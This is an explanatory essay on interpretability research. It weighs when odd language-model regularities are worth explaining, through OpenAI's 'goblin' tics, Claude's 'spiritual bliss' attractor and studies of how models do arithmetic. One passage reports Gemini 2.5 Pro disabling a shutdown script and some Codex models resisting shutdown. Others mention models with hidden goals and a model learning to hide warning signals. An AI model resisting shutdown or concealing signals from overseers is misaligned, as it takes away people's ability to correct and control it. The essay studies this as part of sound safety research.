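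A regularity can be partly due to chance even when no outside data is involved. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 1 about 49% of the time. Enough samples would confirm that the rate differs from 50%. If only ten of the bits matter, there are 1,024 relevant cases, and the circuit may simply happen to output 1 in slightly fewer than half of them. A shortfall of that size would be unremarkable if each case were a coin toss. Discovering that only ten bits matter is useful, but after that there is no further reason for the 49% to find, even though the regularity is real and stable.

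Whether a regularity can be explained depends on which pattern the researcher asks about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks have memorised certain answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and that describing their internals may not give an interesting explanation of how they generalise. For example, a network could be trained to label 10,000 images when the labels are random digits from 0 to 9. Specifying the labels takes 10,000 × log₂10, or about 33,000 bits, and no account that predicts all of them can be much shorter. But "it memorised the training set" is a short and correct explanation of why the network scores 100% on those images and 10% on new ones.

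### Explanations that people could understand

ARC expects its explanations to be as incomprehensible to people as the networks they describe. Most interpretability researchers want explanations they can read, so they need a further assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it, which researchers might measure as a share of the variance explained.

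The principle allows people plenty of help, including time, memory aids and good teaching. It rules out a large or important role for alien concepts, which a network uses but nobody could translate into human terms. Not every concept that people lack today is alien. For example, a network might track a property of protein shapes that no biologist has named, and biologists might learn to recognise it.

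Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true. They also leave the explanatory complexity class undefined, so nobody can yet tell which networks the principle covers. They call the weak form "load-bearing" for the field and say that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider their direction. Interpretability would be worthwhile if the weak form were true, but that is not evidence that it is true.

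They offer an analogy but no stronger support. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But simulating a neural network doesn't require understanding it. A person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea why it assigns one word a higher probability than another.

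The principle is also hard to test. If researchers fail to understand a feature, the concept may be alien, their method may be poor, or they may not have looked for long enough. A success shows only that one concept was understandable. The principle would be easier to assess if researchers recorded what share of the features that affect behaviour they cannot describe, and whether that share falls as methods improve.

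### Peirce's rule against inexplicability

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave a reason to keep looking that doesn't depend on the chance of success. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he argued that the only justification for inferring a hypothesis is that it explains the facts. Supposing that a fact is absolutely inexplicable doesn't explain it, so he concluded that we are never justified in supposing this.

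The argument gives some reason not to give up too easily. The claim that there is no explanation gives researchers no basis for predicting what a network will do next, and a researcher who accepts it stops running the experiments that might prove it wrong.

Peirce's rule concerns what an inquirer may assume, and it gives no reason to raise the probability of finding an explanation. It also applies to facts that are inexplicable in every sense, and no behaviour of a neural network is like that, because the network's arithmetic always explains it. The open question is whether a much shorter explanation exists, and for some objects it is an ordinary mathematical fact that none does.

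It can be reasonable to believe that something probably has no short explanation, even without proof. Strings of bits are an example. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs more than ten bits shorter than N bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. There is generally no way to prove that a particular long string is incompressible in this sense, but it would be odd not to believe it of a string produced by coin tosses. Trained weights aren't produced by coin tosses, so this doesn't show that networks are inexplicable.

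Peirce thought some facts call for explanation more than others. In *The Architecture of Theories* (1891), he remarked that a coin that always lands heads needs explaining, while one that sometimes lands heads and sometimes tails needs no special explanation. In his writing on the economy of research, he also accepted the resources an investigation requires as a proper reason to choose a different one. A researcher can therefore follow his rule and never declare a regularity inexplicable, but still put it aside.

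### The argument that networks resist compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that the explanations exist. They point out that meteorologists do not track individual molecules and that psychologists do not add up the contributions of neurons. Large networks are also complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the useful regularities to appear at a higher level. They still favour interpretability methods that study patterns of activity across many neurons.

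Their main argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If a text that short captured what the model does, somebody could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

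This argument is convincing about whole models. Much of what a language model stores is separate facts about the world, and no paragraph could replace them. The argument is much less convincing about a single regularity over a stated set of inputs, which can have a short explanation even if most of the network is incompressible. Explaining how a model continues "ABABA" or why it overuses a word doesn't require compressing the whole model. In the small networks that do modular addition, one short formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores once researchers isolated a single circle.

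Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases also applies to narrow regularities. A short account captures the typical case but drops the exceptions, which are often important for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task. Those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was at best partial. Such an account may be enough for a researcher who wants to know why a behaviour is common, but not for one who wants a guarantee that it will never occur.

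They also appeal to the field's record, citing visualisations of what neurons respond to, saliency maps, studies of single neurons in the language model BERT, the Chinchilla work and sparse autoencoders. They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Several of these cases do involve claims that failed a test. For example, one BERT neuron seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to something else. But a failed explanation is weak evidence that no explanation exists. The method may have been bad, or the researchers may have described the regularity too broadly.

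Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers general doubt about interpretability by comparing the field with biology. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the attempt is foolish, but it doesn't show that short explanations exist. A table of random numbers is also closed, deterministic and easy to inspect, yet it has no short explanation. Full access to a network makes each hypothesis easier to test, which is a reason to try and also to expect failures to show up sooner.

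Potts lists cases in which studying networks led to better ones, such as the discovery of induction heads, which influenced the design of later models. He concedes that he still has no such success story for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not use any analysis of circuits or activations. The example suggests that knowing the cause in training can be enough to fix a problem, even if nobody ever finds the mechanism in the weights.

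### What two solved cases can show

A more direct reason to keep looking is that strange behaviour in language models has turned out to have short explanations before. Attention sinks and glitch tokens are two of the better examples.

Language models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it contains nothing useful. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) traced this to the standard design's requirement that each head's attention to the tokens it can see add up to 1. When none of those tokens is relevant, the attention must still go somewhere, and every later position can see the first token. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the line breaks worked almost as well as the original tokens, so position mattered more than content.

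The explanation also predicts that sinks should disappear without the rule that attention must add up to 1. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to a billion weights without this rule, and the sinks did not form. What sinks are good for remained unclear for longer. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep the model from blending information from different tokens too much. Potts counts the study of attention sinks among the analyses that have led to fundamental improvements.

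Glitch tokens, which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in early 2023, looked stranger. These were strings that made OpenAI's models misbehave. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a model might output "distribute" or an evasive reply instead. The string was the username of a frequent Reddit poster. A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which its developers compile from a collection of text before training. The username had apparently been common enough in that collection to get its own token, but it was so rare in the training text that the model learned almost nothing about it.

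That account predicts that other models will have glitch tokens too, and that they can be found from the weights, because a token that was barely trained keeps unusual values there. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used such signs to find under-trained tokens in many models, and confirmed by prompting that the models handled them badly. The explanation is short and predicted new cases, but it does not explain why the substitute word was "distribute".

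Both cases show that some oddities in large models have short explanations. We can infer very little from them about how often this happens, since people remember them as examples because somebody solved them. Suppose researchers have met 100 oddities. They would have 20 success stories if 80 of the oddities had short explanations and they had found a quarter of those, but also if only 20 had short explanations and they had found them all. Sixty short explanations would remain to be found in the first case and none in the second.

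Selection also affects the sceptics' evidence, since Hendrycks and Hiscott picked methods that had disappointed. It weakens Potts's point that number theory and neural networks were once considered irrelevant, too, because nobody lists the fields that stayed obscure. A fair estimate would start from a list of oddities written down before anyone had explained them, and would track what happened to each one, including those that people quietly dropped.

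The two solved cases are also unusual in that researchers could explain them without deciphering a complicated mechanism in the learned weights. Attention sinks come from a normalisation rule that engineers chose and that is part of the published design. Glitch tokens apparently come from a mismatch between two collections of text, which researchers had to infer from the vocabulary, the unusual values that the models stored for certain tokens, and the models' behaviour. Both oddities also appeared across many models, which pointed to something the models had in common. When a new regularity recurs across models that share a designed component, these precedents are a reason to look there first and to expect some success. They are a much weaker reason for a long search through one network's weights to explain a regularity found in no other network.

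## Deciding whether the search is worth its cost

Language models have far more odd regularities than anyone has time to explain. Attention sinks and glitch tokens show that a search can succeed, but a researcher also has to consider the consequences of leaving a regularity unexplained, and what else they could achieve in the same weeks.

### Six questions and how they combine

Before starting, it helps to ask how surprising the pattern is given what researchers already know about the model, what harm it could signal, and whether it is spreading. It also helps to ask whether a fix would work without an explanation, whether the explanation would help explain other behaviour, and how much time and compute a first test would take.

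As a rough rule, a search is worth its cost if

p × (L − F + G) > C.

L is the expected loss if nobody acts, F is the part of that loss that a fix could prevent without an explanation, and G is the value of the explanation for other problems. C is the cost of the search, and p is the probability that it finds the right explanation. Under the rule, the right explanation would let the developer prevent all of the remaining loss, which is a generous assumption.

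L depends mostly on how harmful the habit is and how widely it spreads. A habit that grows with each new version will do more damage than one that appears only in a model the developer is about to withdraw. How surprising the habit is mainly affects p and G. If it mirrors the training data, there is little to find. If it contradicts what researchers believed about the training, they are wrong about something, and the mistake may matter elsewhere.

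Suppose a model's verbal habit would take up 300 hours of a company's time in complaints and repairs. An instruction in the system prompt would prevent 200 of those hours. An explanation would let the company prevent the remaining 100 and save another 100 on other problems, so a search with a 25% chance of success is worth 0.25 × 200 = 50 hours. If the search would take 80 hours, the company should add the instruction and skip the search.

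A short first test can justify starting a search that would not be worth committing to in full. Suppose five hours of work would show whether most of the cases come from one product setting. There is a 30% chance that they do, which would raise the search's chance of success to 70%. If they don't, the chance falls to about 6%, which keeps the average at 25%. The company would continue only after a positive result, when the search has an expected net value of 0.7 × 200 − 80 = 60 hours. The whole plan is therefore worth 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 13 hours.

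Nobody knows these quantities with any precision, and in this example doubling p would justify the full search from the start. But writing them down lets researchers see what they disagree about. Two researchers may agree that a pattern is strange and harmless, yet disagree about whether to keep searching because one of them expects the explanation to be useful elsewhere.

The considerations in this decision can conflict. Patterns that could signal serious harm are often hard to explain, because they appear in large models over long series of actions. A search for their cause may be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed, since leaving them unexplained carries some chance of a disaster. A fix that works can make an explanation harder to find, as when an instruction in the system prompt hides a habit without removing its cause. If the developer waits, a spreading pattern becomes easier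 to trace as cases accumulate, but meanwhile they may start training the next model on affected data.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such decisions. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI thought this did not look "especially alarming" and apparently did not investigate further at the time.

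That decision was defensible at the time. A rise of 175% means the word appeared 2.75 times as often, but OpenAI has not published the starting rate. If one reply in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before, fewer than three in 10,000 did afterwards. The word was harmless, and an instruction could suppress it if it became annoying. Still, two related words had risen with the same release, and a first test, such as splitting the counts by product setting, would have taken little work. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone tried this in November.

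With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise, and a second analysis found where most of it came from. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly.

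Several of the answers had now changed. The habit had grown over several releases, so ignoring it would do more harm, and because it was concentrated, the team had a specific place to look. The Nerdy prompt explained some of the playfulness, but the growth across releases suggested that something in training was amplifying the habit.

The team looked at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces outputs, each output gets an automatic score (the reward), and the high-scoring kinds become more likely. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because in 76.2% of the datasets it tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

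This did not explain why goblins also appeared when nobody had chosen Nerdy. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred beyond the prompt. It also described a loop that could reinforce the habit. Training rewards playful outputs, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of those outputs as examples for the model to imitate, which strengthens the habit further. OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

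OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the instruction against goblins to Codex's prompt.

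### What an earlier search would have saved

If the November check had led OpenAI to the reward, the company might have removed it before GPT-5.5 began training. Users would have seen fewer goblins, and Codex would not have needed the instruction. These are small benefits. The larger one would have been in G, because a reward that spreads a harmless word beyond its intended setting could also spread something worse. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing models and fixing problems at their root, and the company would have had them some months sooner.

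But hindsight can make the case for an earlier search look stronger than it was. The November check covered other verbal tics, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of them had also become more common. A policy of investigating goblins then would have meant investigating every harmless word with a similar rise, including those that later went away on their own. It would probably have been better to run the quick test on all of them and search further only where the test showed a concentration.

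The published evidence also leaves much of the explanation untested. Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew Nerdy, but this is weak evidence that the reward caused them. Nerdy accounted for two thirds of the mentions, so if its users had switched to a setting with the ordinary rate, the total would have fallen by about two thirds whatever the cause. A direct test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the reward and one without. OpenAI reports no such test, and GPT-5.5 doesn't provide one because its training examples already contained goblins.

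The 76.2% figure is hard to interpret without the number of datasets. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would still score higher in about half of the datasets by chance. With 21 datasets, 76.2% would mean 16 of them, and chance alone would produce at least 16 about 1.3% of the time. That would be only modest evidence, because OpenAI noticed this signal for standing out from others. With several hundred datasets, chance would be very unlikely to explain the result. OpenAI also reports no comparison with other playful words, so the reward may have been higher for whimsical language in general.

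A personal blog post, *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, lists other omissions, including confidence intervals and how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward and the reused examples. It also raises the possibility that users imitated the model and fed its style back to it.

The evidence was probably good enough for deciding what to fix. Removing one reward and filtering some data takes few resources compared with training a second large model, and both steps made sense even if the reward was only one of several causes. Nobody had to examine the network's activations. The explanation covers only a cause in training, and how GPT-5.5's weights produce mentions of goblins remains unknown.

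### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

In May 2025, Anthropic described a stranger regularity in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its tests of the model. When researchers connected two copies of Claude with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom", the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90–100% of conversations. They went on to express profuse gratitude, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations in one set, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not intentionally trained for it.

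The pattern is far more surprising than a fashionable word, and it is frequent enough to be clear without a statistical test. Its harm is harder to judge. In automated audits that gave Claude a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, even though some of the tasks were harmful. A developer who leaves agents to work together for hours would want to know why they drift from their task.

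Later evidence on harm is mildly reassuring. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked models hazardous science questions after each model had talked with a copy of itself. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve, and it rose more after conversations that reached the bliss state. But the conversations that reached that state and those that didn't came mostly from different models, so the comparison is weak. A dialogue about arithmetic also made one of the models safer, which suggests that the spiritual content may not matter much.

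It also seems possible to prevent the bliss without explaining it. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before any bliss. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish, who both worked on the experiments, said that prompts steering the conversation elsewhere also prevented it.

Some of these answers favor a search, because the pattern is surprising and a first experiment only requires letting models talk. But the known harm is small and simple measures avoid it, so the case for a long search depends on whether the explanation would help with other kinds of drift. Anthropic published the observation without an explanation, and Fish said that they had "kind of hoped" somebody else would work it out. Leaving the work to others is a reasonable way to save effort, but the cause may lie in Claude's training, which outsiders could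 not see.

### Whether anyone has explained it

The best-known explanation is the blogger Scott Alexander's, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). He proposed that Claude has a bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss, too slight to notice in an ordinary reply. When two copies talk, each builds on what the other just wrote, so the bias grows. He compared this to an AI system repeatedly redrawing its own image until a barely visible tendency becomes a caricature.

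Small increases could plausibly compound into a large one. If each message were 10% more spiritual than the one before, on some suitable scale, the tone would be 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as strong after 50 messages. With a 2% increase per message, it would be less than three times as strong. Whether the explanation works therefore depends on how much each message adds, which researchers could measure.

Bowman thought the feedback account "feels about right", but it leaves two things unexplained. Fish was surprised that two copies almost always went to this particular extreme, though not that they would go to some extreme. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that simple amplification should make conversations increasingly manic, but they calm into near silence. Bowman added that we can learn little about the origin of the behaviour by comparing the Claude models, because their training differs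 in so many ways.

Later work has shown that models commonly settle into some end state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages were distinct from those of other models. To measure this, they turned each message into a list of numbers and divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final messages by the spread of the model's own. A value above 1 means that the distance between models is greater than the variation within a model, and every model scored between 1.5 and 4.1. The pattern also appeared when the copies had no assigned sides, and selected debates ended in similar places when rerun with three random seeds.

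Models also differ in where their free conversations lead. According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 tend to start designing and building things. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later experiments, reports that consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity", and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself. A researcher who had spent a year on the mechanism in Opus 4 would have been explaining a habit that other habits had partly replaced in newer Claude models.

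Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the bliss state within the first half, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it at all. The state is clearly not unique to one developer, but something about the model must matter, because three of the seven mostly stayed out of it in the same kind of dialogue. Their suggestion that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue and not the characteristics of a particular model therefore doesn't follow from these results. A Claude model also classified the conversations, using a list of phases that already included "spiritual/meditative convergence", and it may have been quick to recognise them.

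Alternatively, long conversations may wear away the effects of assistant training, so the model falls back on habits it learned from predicting text. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* includes a comment from its author tentatively suggesting this. The evidence came from Olmo, a family of models with public copies saved at several stages of training. Early copies repeated the same tokens, much as the untrained assistant would, and later ones became more coherent. This explanation could account for some models degenerating into repetition, but it doesn't obviously predict gratitude and Sanskrit.

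The pattern remains largely unexplained. Amplification is a good candidate explanation for why conversations run to extremes, but nobody has shown why Claude's ended in bliss, and Ko and Geiping still described the phenomenon as "overall poorly understood". The next step need not be expensive. Researchers could run the same conversations on copies of a model saved at different stages of training and see when the bliss theme appears, though only Anthropic can do this for Claude.

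### Whether to judge the work by tasks

The question of how much effort such puzzles deserve is part of a larger dispute about research priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why their team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They had found progress disappointing, both in their own work, which included sparse autoencoders, and in other people's. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complex environments and long written reasoning.

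They recommend choosing a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task, a measurable test of progress towards that goal. For the proxy task, they suggest options such as finding the hidden goal of a model that other researchers have trained to have one, or predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its reasoning, and developing new ones only after these fail. They allow research driven by curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end.

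The same team's study of shutdown resistance shows how informative a quick first test can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and it sometimes disabled a script after a warning that the script would shut it down before it finished. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, so L was potentially very large. The team read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. A long study of its activations would have been a poor way to begin. But researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the result doesn't apply to every model.

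OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, speaking for himself and not for his team, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares outside tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, because each experiment gives only a little information and the picture can be misleading. A proper debugger, by contrast, quickly exposes false assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, so he would rather know why a safety method works than rely on one that only seems to work today.

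Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of whether an explanation matches a network, so researchers use weaker measures and try to work up to stricter ones. He also cites progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so in new models trained to be easy to interpret, and it is not yet clear that the method will work on existing models. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the potential benefit justifies the risk.

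One reader replying to Gao's post doubted that anyone could hold enough detail in mind to understand a whole model. This reader added that even a rigorous answer to one narrow question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. Another reader supported Gao, arguing that simpler methods are limited and that a model may learn to hide a warning signal if developers use that signal to shape it. The second reader thought a research direction should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

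*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply to Nanda, objects that proxy tasks make research on a network's internals, which takes a lot of resources, compete with methods that only look at outputs. The work that survives is then whatever scored well, even if it produced no understanding. This is a real risk when the task is a poor stand-in for the goal. But if reading a model's reasoning solves the problem as well as studying its circuits, a developer who only wants the problem solved should choose whichever method takes fewer resources. The objection is stronger for research whose main product is a tool or an idea that others will use later.

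Much of the dispute is about G and the period over which to count it. Explaining goblins could never justify the work of inventing a new way to read networks, but a method that worked on hundreds of later problems might. It would be unfair to weigh all of that work against the first regularity the method explained, but researchers could justify any search by citing uses that nobody can name. For deciding whether to investigate one habit, the pragmatic advice is usually better, because it starts with easy tests and requires a prediction that can fail. Researchers should judge ambitious research by what it could do for many habits together.

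### Whether AI agents have made searches cheaper

If AI agents can do much of the work, C falls and more regularities become worth a first test. An agent helped in the goblin case, where OpenAI found the suspicious reward by using Codex to compare the training outputs. But OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this saved, or whether a simple script written by a person would have found the same thing. People had already narrowed the search by noticing the habit and tracing it to the Nerdy personality.

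The AI-written translation of the Breakout network into Python suggests that agents can sometimes go further and recover a whole mechanism, though that network was small and unusually simple. There is much less evidence that they can do this for large models, and the idea that AI labour will make ambitious interpretability practical is still mostly a forecast.

Madras and colleagues found that automated methods report many patterns that are not real, so making searches easier can also create work. If an agent lets a team look for patterns with a tenth of the effort, and the team responds by looking for ten times as many, the team will also have about ten times as many false leads to rule out. The effort saved depends on whether agents can also check those leads reliably.

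## Framing rival explanations that predict different results

A correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if rival explanations predicted the same result. Researchers often start with one explanation and count each result it predicts correctly as support. It is better to list the rivals before testing any of them, write down what each one predicts, and run the experiment on which the predictions differ most.

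### How much a result can count

Suppose a researcher thinks explanations A and B are equally likely, so the odds between them are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after an experiment:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if A is true) / (probability of the result if B is true).

Suppose explanations A and B start at even odds. If an experiment's result has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, observing it moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of A. A second, independent result of the same strength would move them to 16 to 1. If the result has a probability of 0.8 under both, the odds stay at 1 to 1. The researcher may still feel encouraged because the result fits A, although it fits B equally well.

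Leaving a plausible explanation off the list also distorts the calculation. Suppose a third explanation, C, was as likely as the others before the experiment and, like A, gives the result a probability of 0.8. After the experiment, A and C each have a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8), or about 44%, but a researcher who had never thought of C would put A at 80%.

These probabilities are guesses, and it is easy to adjust a guess once the result is known. Writing them down beforehand makes that harder.

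### Five kinds of rival

Most explanations of a regularity in a language model belong to one of five kinds. Suppose a model picks 7 in 60% of its replies when people ask it for a random number from 1 to 10.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A cause in the training data or reward | A similar model with different training data or rewards picks 7 much less often |
| A cause in the prompt or tokenisation | The rate falls when researchers reword the request, or ask for "seven" and not "7" |
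| One general mechanism inside the network | Removing one small part lowers the rate for every wording, and changes other "random" choices, such as colours |
| Many small special-case rules | Removing any one part lowers the rate slightly, and removing several lowers it a lot |
| No common cause | The rate varies widely between wordings, and a change that lowers it for one does nothing for the others |

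Rewording the request is a good first test because it takes a few minutes and the explanations predict different results. Removing parts of the network takes much longer, and is only worth doing if the pattern persists after the rewording. OpenAI's investigation of goblins also began with an easy comparison, between personality settings.

Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, training text full of people choosing 7 could have taught the network a single mechanism for favouring it, so evidence that the text caused the preference would not be evidence against the mechanism. Explanations are rivals only if they answer the same question, so a researcher should first decide whether to ask how the network learned to favour 7 or how it does so now.

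### How language models add numbers

A language model that answers 226 − 68 in one step could be recalling a stored answer, following a general method, or combining many small rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued for the third explanation in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all of which treat a number such as 226 as a single token.

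Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic arithmetic operations. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to keep that figure high. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that people can recognise. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers call such a rule a heuristic, and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic, although people had drawn up the list in advance.

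If the rules matter, removing the neurons for one rule should mostly lower accuracy on the problems to which it applies. When Nikankin and colleagues did this, accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. Each answer also depends on several rules at once. Removing neurons for several of the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer for the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

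They also tested two rival explanations of the model's mistakes. Either too few rules applied to the problems it got wrong, or the rules that applied pushed too weakly towards the right answer. If too few rules applied, fewer of these neurons should apply to the failed problems than to the solved ones. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more of them applied to the failures, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. The total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker in the failures, as the second explanation predicts.

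Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a helix, which combines a straight line with four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle with T = 10 records the last digit, so 36 and 86 sit at the same point on it. The circle with T = 2 records whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds a and b by rotating these circles to produce the helix for a + b. This is the Clock method, which researchers had already found in small networks trained on modular addition.

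To test the representation, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activations for a with those from another sum. At the best layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Approximating the inserted activations with a fitted helix, which takes nine numbers, raised the score by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The researchers then fitted similar curves to the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance. But they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and the claim that the model uses the Clock algorithm depends on that step.

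The accounts overlap more than a reader would expect from their titles. Take a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5. It follows a small rule about last digits, and its response is also a wave that repeats every ten. Both accounts predict that removing it will hurt sums that end in 5, so that result would barely change their relative odds. Inserting the helix doesn't distinguish them either, because neurons that follow small rules could read their inputs from a helix. The experiments count mainly against other explanations, such as the idea that the model stores the answer to each sum separately.

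They do differ about whether a few circles and a line describe everything important. The parallel pathways that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that they don't, because some of the features involved respond to sums that begin with particular digits, which circles describe poorly. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rough size of the numbers, the path that computes the last digit was unaffected, as expected if the two paths are separate.

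But a pathway that follows a narrow rule about last digits can still be used in different contexts. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It is also active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, because the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

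*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) described the literature as an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, and tried to connect them by following addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, made more progress by finding a narrower question on which two explanations predict different results. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as points on a circle. When asked which month is six months after August, the model could move six places around that circle, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the right answer, but 2 and 14 are the same point on a circle of twelve, so a model using the first method would not represent 14 separately from 2.

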